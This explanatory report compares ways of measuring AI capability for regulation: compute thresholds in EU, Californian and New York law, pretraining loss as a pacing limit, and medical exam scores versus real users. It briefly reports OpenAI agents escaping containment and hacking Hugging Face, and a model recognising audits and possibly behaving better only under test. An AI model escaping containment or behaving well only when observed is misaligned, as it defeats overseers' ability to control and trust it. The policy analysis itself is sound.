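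The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose such risks. Unless the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. These duties have applied since August 2025.

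California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model above the threshold is a "frontier model", and anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer". According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

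The heavier duties also depend on revenue. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, these are risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The analysis also notes that the law sets no particular standard for managing these risks, so a developer only has to explain whether and how it manages them. Large developers must also submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. LegiScan's *Bill Text* describes these submissions as confidential.

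Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so not every serious event involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is reportable. After OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

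New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Like SB 53, it applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

These laws require notification, testing and disclosure for models that exceed the threshold, but none bans a model for exceeding it. The case for using so rough a measure depends on the consequences being limited to such requirements.

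### What a count of training operations leaves out

A count of operations does not measure how much the model learned from each one. That depends partly on algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the method of adjusting its weights. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range five to fourteen months). At that pace, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about 27 months later.

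Training efficiency may depend more on data than on algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the published model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, trained many of the combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 44, halving every 13 months.

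Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the split could differ for frontier models. Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a network design saves 10 per cent at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many real improvements behave like that, small experiments understate how much algorithms contribute.

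The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the two models were level on a broad knowledge exam, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 90 per cent against Llama's 74 on a set of mathematics problems and 59 against 51 on graduate-level science questions. Training compute therefore ranks the models in the wrong order on those two tests. The EU's threshold falls between their compute figures, so the law presumes systemic risk for Llama but not for DeepSeek-V3.

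That comparison leaves out some computation, because DeepSeek also trained the model on examples generated by another of its models. The EU's cumulative count includes the operations used to generate such synthetic data, but SB 53's list does not mention them. A developer could therefore move work from training to data generation and report a lower number in California for an equally capable model.

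Both laws count post-training operations, but an operation used in post-training can improve a model far more than one used in pretraining. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning than they did then. A threshold includes the operations used for it, but gives them the same weight as pretraining operations.

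An operation count made before a model's release cannot include the computation later used to run it. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on visual puzzles in two settings. With the same training compute, the model scored 75.7 per cent in the first setting and 87.5 per cent in the second, which used 172 times as much computation to answer.

Researchers can name these omitted factors and estimate some of them on average, but no formula like the iron law of processor performance turns 10^26 operations and a description of the data into a level of capability.

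### McCandlish's disclosure

Until late 2026, people outside the leading companies mostly assumed that frontier models used more than 10^26 operations in training. In early December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief architect of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less, including models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used "considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread that quotes the post, reports his later clarification that the count includes post-training. SB 53 also counts post-training, so his measure is close to the law's.

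The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. He guesses that the first Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 and that Anthropic's methods have since become about three times as efficient. If so, a new model as capable as Fable 5 would need about 10^26 operations, and one more efficiency improvement would bring it below that level. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so this calculation is only an illustration.

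Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave the company's explanation at about the same time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The article mainly responds to a proposal from OpenAI to base limits on pretraining loss, but it also discusses compute. According to a Chinese news report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has driven so much of the recent growth in capability that total training compute has become a poor indicator of capability. He expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it does nothing to slow its own research.

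By the end of 2026, the more pressing problem with the Californian law was that some frontier models stayed below its threshold. In October 2025 Orrick had expected cheaper computing and continued investment to push more models over the threshold, so that a law aimed at a few rich companies would gradually reach many others, which may still happen.

### A measurement or a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, had warned of this in her 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat the 180-billion-weight Falcon. Comparing these two models by size overstates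 the difference in compute. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth as many weights, but it trained on over four times as much text, so by the usual estimate it used about a fifth of the compute. Ranking the two by training compute would still put the weaker model first.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the thresholds while accepting that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They saw a threshold as a first filter to identify models that regulators should examine more closely, with tests of the models themselves then used to determine what precautions they need. Compute suits the first step because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. A benchmark score lacks the last two advantages because it exists only after training and depends on who runs the test and how hard they try.

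The two positions are closer than they look, since Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The main disagreement is over how much error is acceptable in a filter. A medical screening test can raise many false alarms if a cheap second test clears the healthy patients, but it must not miss many sick ones, because nobody examines them again. Similarly, a compute threshold does little harm if it catches a weak model that evaluators soon clear. If it misses a strong one, the European Commission can still designate that model on other grounds, but SB 53 has no such step.

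By that standard, 10^26 was failing as a filter for models by the end of 2026. Most of Anthropic's releases that year fell below it, including some that were among the most capable models in the world when they appeared. It may still work as a filter for companies. One training run above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and because of its revenue it must then publish a framework. But transparency reports are compulsory only for models that themselves exceed the threshold. If Kaplan is right about where training is heading, a company could eventually lead the field without training any model above the threshold, and SB 53 would not apply to it.

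When a compute threshold misses a capable model, part of the harm is lost information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks on which later policy can build, and lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape it. A threshold that leaves out capable models gives legislators a smaller and biased sample, because the omitted models are the ones whose developers needed the fewest operations.

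Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, 机器之心 reports. That would match the EU's number and probably bring back many of the missing models, although "considerably less" than 10^26 could also mean less than 10^25. The tenfold cut would offset a little over two years of efficiency gains at Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving, and between three and four years at the rate implied by Patel and Han. SB 53 already requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and allows it to recommend changes, but the legislature has to enact them.

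Hooker preferred a threshold that moves with the field, for example one that covers a fixed top share of each year's models by compute, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would stay near the frontier without new legislation, but it would not correct cases where compute ranks models in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V3 would still rank far below Llama 3.1 405B, wherever the threshold was set. To correct such cases, regulators need to be able to add a model based on other evidence, as the European Commission can.

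California may come to rely less on operation counts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. If the legislature adopts them in that form, a developer could not escape the basic duties by staying under an operation count. Regulators would then have to check many more companies, which a simple threshold is meant to avoid.

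Regulators could also choose companies by their total resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed applying the rules to developers that spend very large sums on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, whatever the size of any one model. This approach fits the facts of 2026 better than a limit on each training run. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer's total resources can therefore remain a fair guide to which companies are likely to produce the strongest models, even when the compute used in a single training run is not. The rule would miss a small group that copies the leaders' methods cheaply, and regulators would still have to test a company's models to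 find out which are dangerous.

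## Pretraining loss and the capability of finished models

A count of training operations records what a developer put into a model, whereas pretraining loss measures part of what came out. To calculate it, the developer runs the base model over text that was not in its training data and notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability given to the first token, p₂ to the second and so on:

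loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token. After "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 10 per cent, then "like" 50 per cent and "chocolate" 20 per cent. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, 1.54, is the loss, and the perplexity is 4.6, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens each time. If the model gave "chocolate" 40 per cent instead, the loss would be 1.30 and the perplexity 3.7. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A model that gives zero probability to a token that then occurs has an infinite loss.

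### Why researchers trust loss

Loss reflects improvements that don't change a model's exam score. Suppose the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 5 to 30 per cent, while the probability it gives to a wrong answer stays at 40 per cent. The model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the answer token falls from 3.0 to 1.2. Averaged over millions of tokens, such changes produce a smooth loss curve.

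The curve is also predictable. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted an equation to their losses, where W is the number of weights and T the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ W^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ T^0.28

The equation gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times as many weights and tokens would need a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81. Later researchers revised the equation's constants but kept its form. Equations like this let developers test a design cheaply before paying for a large run, and researchers have predicted a model's loss from experiments that used 300 times less compute.

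The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Loss therefore has a floor, but models approach it slowly, and small differences in loss remain measurable long after models can answer an exam's hardest questions.

Loss is connected with what models can do. In experiments published in 2023, perplexity predicted results on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of the model's size, and it predicted behaviour better than either size or training compute did. That supports placing loss closer to use than compute on the scale from component counts to use.

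The connection is weaker for a single test. A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. If the right answer rises from 20 to 30 per cent but the most tempting wrong answer rises from 15 to 35, the loss falls but the model now answers incorrectly. Researchers showed in 2025 that this is a large part of why test scores are harder to predict than loss. Another group that year trained models with up to 17 billion weights and predicted test accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training. This worked better than predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy, because errors in the two steps compound.

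A model with lower pretraining loss can even perform worse after post-training. OLMo-1B is a small open model whose developers released versions from different points in its pretraining. In 2025, researchers gave two of these versions the same training to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although the extra pretraining had improved the base model. The difference is small and the model is tiny by current standards, but the benefits of pretraining and post-training evidently do not simply add together.

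### OpenAI's loss curve

Companies rarely publish the loss of their leading models, because competitors could learn from it how good their data and methods are. OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training.

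Pachocki's case for the measure starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. Storing a token takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it into less space. He thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on an enormous amount of data, so tracking how good the compressors are should show where AI is heading.

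He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. According to 机器之心, he built the limits around loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage is risky.

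In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses of 13 models. The best fit was two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. According to 机器之心's report on the analysis, the true ratio could be between about 4 and 10.

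A fall of 0.022 in the loss raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token by about 2 per cent, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17 per cent. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or 47 per cent, and the internal model has 0.732, or 48 per cent. The acceleration is surprising because equations like DeepMind's imply that the loss should have fallen more and more slowly if compute had kept growing at a steady pace and nothing else had changed.

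### Doubts about the measurement

Part of the curve's shape could come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, and for each model the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 200. The loss is 0.80 if the model's tokenizer divides the page into 250 tokens, and 1.00 if it divides the page into 200 longer tokens.

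OpenAI changed to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this change. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The change would not by itself explain the steep fall since February 2026. It also does not affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's public software lists the same tokenizer for all four.

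A standard correction is to divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens. Losses from different companies are not comparable without an adjustment like this and a shared set of texts. Anthropic reports 0.313 for Claude 1, its model of March 2023. That is far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 only because Anthropic uses its own data and units.

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that OpenAI measured loss on code, and that developers have been putting more code into their training data, so the models may have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting anything else. Ord also suspected that the whole shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small.

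Some evidence counts against Ord's first point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a forum post of 30 November 2026, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all more recent than any of the models' training data. The three perplexities correlated strongly, which suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for other text, though a correlation across open models does not rule out a tilt towards code in OpenAI's models.

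Anthropic's figures bear on the second point, because the company measured its own models on its own data and its curve also steepens. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. The second rate, which includes an unreleased model, is more than twice the first. The acceleration therefore appears to be real, but it is much smaller at Anthropic than the sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI.

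### GPT-4.5 and o3

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in a reply to Pachocki. He praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it would make a poor limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report the same figures from his charts.

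| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Ranking GPT-4.5 and o3 by pretraining loss produces an order error. GPT-4.5 has the clearly better base model, but o3 scores 12 points higher. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum capability but sets no maximum.

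Pretraining loss understates the differences in capability among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, since a difference of 0.002 in loss corresponds to 22 points on the index. The three Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. These gains came with reinforcement learning that trained the models to reason at length before answering, so the factor that pretraining loss omits is post-training.

The share of the gain that comes from post-training alone is hard to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes three changes that came within a few months of each other in 2024: more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more computation spent on each answer. All three are reflected in the index scores but not in pretraining loss. On three of Epoch AI's four measures of progress, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about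 two to three times as fast as other models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still active in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the timing at individual companies also points to post-training. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether the cause was the same improvement in reinforcement learning, made later. Anthropic's loss curve shows that its base models also improved between early 2025 and April 2026, which complicates this explanation.

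All of this evidence compares loss with test results, not with how well models work in deployment. Kaplan's figures show that loss and an index of benchmarks rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in different orders, but not which model was more useful to its customers.

Which model scores higher can also depend on the test. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 answered about 62 per cent correctly and o3 about 49 per cent, which is the order their losses suggest. This would be explained by Raschka's account, in which pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. A test of recall depends more on pretraining than a test of mathematics does.

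Epoch AI found a related pattern across four measures. The three that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on the unusual machine-learning problems of WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only a year of earlier results for comparison. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not trained for. An index weighted towards checkable tasks may therefore overstate how poorly pretraining loss tracks capability in other kinds of work.

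Loss is also a misleading measure of the pace of progress. In the eleven months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3, the loss hardly changed, while the ECI rose at about 24 points a year. Over the next 19 months, from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141, roughly seventy times as much as in the first period, while the ECI rose at about 17 points a year. Loss therefore greatly understated the first gain relative to the second. 机器之心 reports that METR noticed the same mismatch, as the ECI has not accelerated nearly as much as the loss since the start of 2026.

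Among Anthropic's models from June to November 2026, loss did much better. 机器之心 gives both figures for four released models and three internal ones:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
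| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The seven models form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss scores higher on the index. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scores 1.6 points more than the August internal model despite a higher loss. All seven models come from one company within half a year, so their post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, probably varied much less than it did between GPT-4.5 and o3. IPC likewise predicts running time when the instruction count stays the same.

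That agreement could still overstate how well loss predicts capability. The later models had more recent post-training as well as better base models, so a ranking by release date would also have done well. Separating the two influences requires models whose losses and release dates are less closely correlated.

### Ivanov's regression

Open-weight models make this possible, because their developers often release the base model along with the finished one and anyone can measure the loss. Ivanov took the reasoning models for which both a base model and an ECI score were available, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. He then fitted an equation:

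index score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

He adjusted log-perplexity so that it did not depend on the tokenizer. The coefficient b is the effect of a better base model at a given release date. The coefficient c is the number of points gained per year among models whose base models predict text equally well, so it estimates the progress that loss does not measure.

Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two developers started from equally good base models and released their finished models a year apart, the later one should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The estimate for c is 52 per cent of that rate, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent, so roughly half the speed of progress on the index remains when loss does not improve.

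The equation fits well, with loss and release date together accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The 52 per cent estimate hardly changes when the perplexities come from web text instead of code. It moved further when Ivanov restricted the data more severely, for instance to one company's models, but 52 per cent stayed within the margins of error.

Release date stands in for every improvement over time that does not appear in the loss, including longer reasoning and any tuning of models to the benchmarks, so the result should not be read as the share of progress due to post-training. The two numbers in the division also come from different groups of models, the 6.9 from all 19 and the 13.3 only from those that led the field.

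The regression covers only reasoning models, so it misses the jump in scores that came with the first of them. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in eleven months with almost no change in loss, more than three times Ivanov's rate. Those scores come from Anthropic's version of the index, so the comparison is approximate. Scores can rise much faster when somebody invents a new kind of post-training than when everyone is refining an existing one.

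Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. Open-weight developers may train on the output of stronger closed models, in which case some of their gains at a fixed loss depend on another company's pretraining. The figure also describes a time when developers were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a limit on loss, they would move people and computers into post-training. Progress there might then speed up, or it might slow down if further post-training depends on better base models.

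### Limits based on loss

Ivanov points out that if the 52 per cent did carry over, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. He does not think this counts against the proposal, since half speed may be better than full speed and could even be the right speed.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project and favour slowing it down, take a similar view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, which could then build still stronger systems without breaking the limit Pachocki proposed. But they see this as a reason to add further limits, and on balance they would welcome Pachocki's if a reasonable third party enforced it.

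Pachocki had anticipated much of this criticism. According to Larsen and colleagues' summary of his post, he acknowledged that loss is hard to compare across companies, does not correspond to specific dangerous abilities, has an unknown minimum and does not account for advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same texts.

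They worry more about gaming. A company under a limit wants its loss to look worse than it is, unlike a company advertising an exam score, which wants the score to look better. In their deliberately silly example, a developer builds a model that gives zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they could miss subtler methods.

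According to 机器之心, Kaplan describes several ways to raise pretraining loss that need not involve deliberate cheating. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, and a different schedule can leave the loss higher. They can add other training goals to next-token prediction, or replace it with a method such as text diffusion, in which the model refines a whole passage at once. They can also let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning.

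This kind of gaming exploits a factor that the metric omits, as padding a program with useless instructions does for IPC. The company lets the pretraining loss rise, then uses post-training to make up for what the base model lacks, and the loss measurement does not capture that improvement. It also costs the company little, Kaplan argues, because no customer pays for a low loss. To lower its score on an index of finished models, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

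Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and the data, and give the base model a little extra training to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Even then, it might be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company could have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or train its model to predict several tokens at once.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to use smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. Companies might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous than the current approach. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), and if one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training reinforces that behaviour.

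In support, Kaplan published results from automated audits of four models post-trained in the same batch. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, with Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The models with stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better only during the test. The evidence is also limited to four models from one company.

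Kaplan concedes that stronger base models carry a danger. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning have less to read. Kaplan answers that the AI systems used for monitoring can improve along with the models they watch. That may be true, but it depends on companies using their better models for monitoring as quickly as they use them for everything else.

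Under a limit on loss, companies could also keep discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues warn that the accumulated methods could leak, or let a company catch up very quickly once the limit ended or the company chose to break it. They would also restrict research into pretraining methods. They note that other ways of slowing down have comparable problems, and that a delay can still be worth having if the later burst of progress undoes only part of it.

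Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, which Faisal lists: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results on models that outsiders cannot use. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for "other measurements", so the disagreement is mainly over how much should depend on loss.

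The strongest reason to keep using pretraining loss is that it is available early. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, or forecast it before the run begins, but can calculate a capability score only after post-training, when the finished model may already be in use inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies cover that interval by waiting a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

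## Exam scores and the people who rely on the answers

Exams test the finished model, so exam scores are closer to actual use than pretraining loss is. Language models now score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams. But an exam question supplies every fact needed for the answer, and only the model's answer is marked. The score therefore doesn't measure whether patients know what to tell the model, can work out which part of its reply matters, and can act on it.

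### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions that had led them to choose it. The three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

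One group of participants used the language model GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
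|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | about 69% | – |
| Participants' final answers after using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models' own scores overstated the results in use by at least 60 percentage points for conditions and 12 for actions. They were also a poor guide to which tool would help more. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with models (95 per cent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and the groups chose the right action about equally often. Anyone who knew that the models alone were right 95 per cent of the time would have expected a chatbot to be more helpful than a search engine.

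Some of the loss occurred before the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, although they almost always found one when given the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out some necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

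A larger loss came after the models had replied. Even if every correct final answer came from the model, participants repeated a relevant condition only about half the time that the model had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39 per cent were relevant, little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Testing a model alone hides this difficulty, because its answer is scored as correct if it includes one relevant condition, whatever else it suggests. Most participants could not pick out the right suggestion, though a doctor probably could.

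The scores were also a poor guide to which of the three models to use. Llama 3 did best alone and Command R+ did worst. In conversation, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

A score that is always too high by the same amount can still be useful, because a developer can subtract the difference. Bean and colleagues checked whether exam scores could be corrected this way. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a set of questions modeled on medical licensing exams. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on the relevant questions with the results of the people who had used that model.

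The model's exam score was higher than its users' score in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for actions. But the size of the gap varied so much that the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, and no fixed correction would convert one into the other. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

Developers can also test a model on simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play someone who is ill. The researchers repeated their experiment with 300 such conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, which was much closer to real people's score than the exam result was. They were still a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing a course of action,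 people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two scores. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

The study is itself an imperfect measure of real use. The participants were not ill, and each was paid £2.25. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. They regard their results as a lower bound on performance, but they leave open whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between exam scores and use.

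### Newer models and trained clinicians

A better model could make up for a patient's incomplete account by asking questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and a properly stated case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for doctors to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

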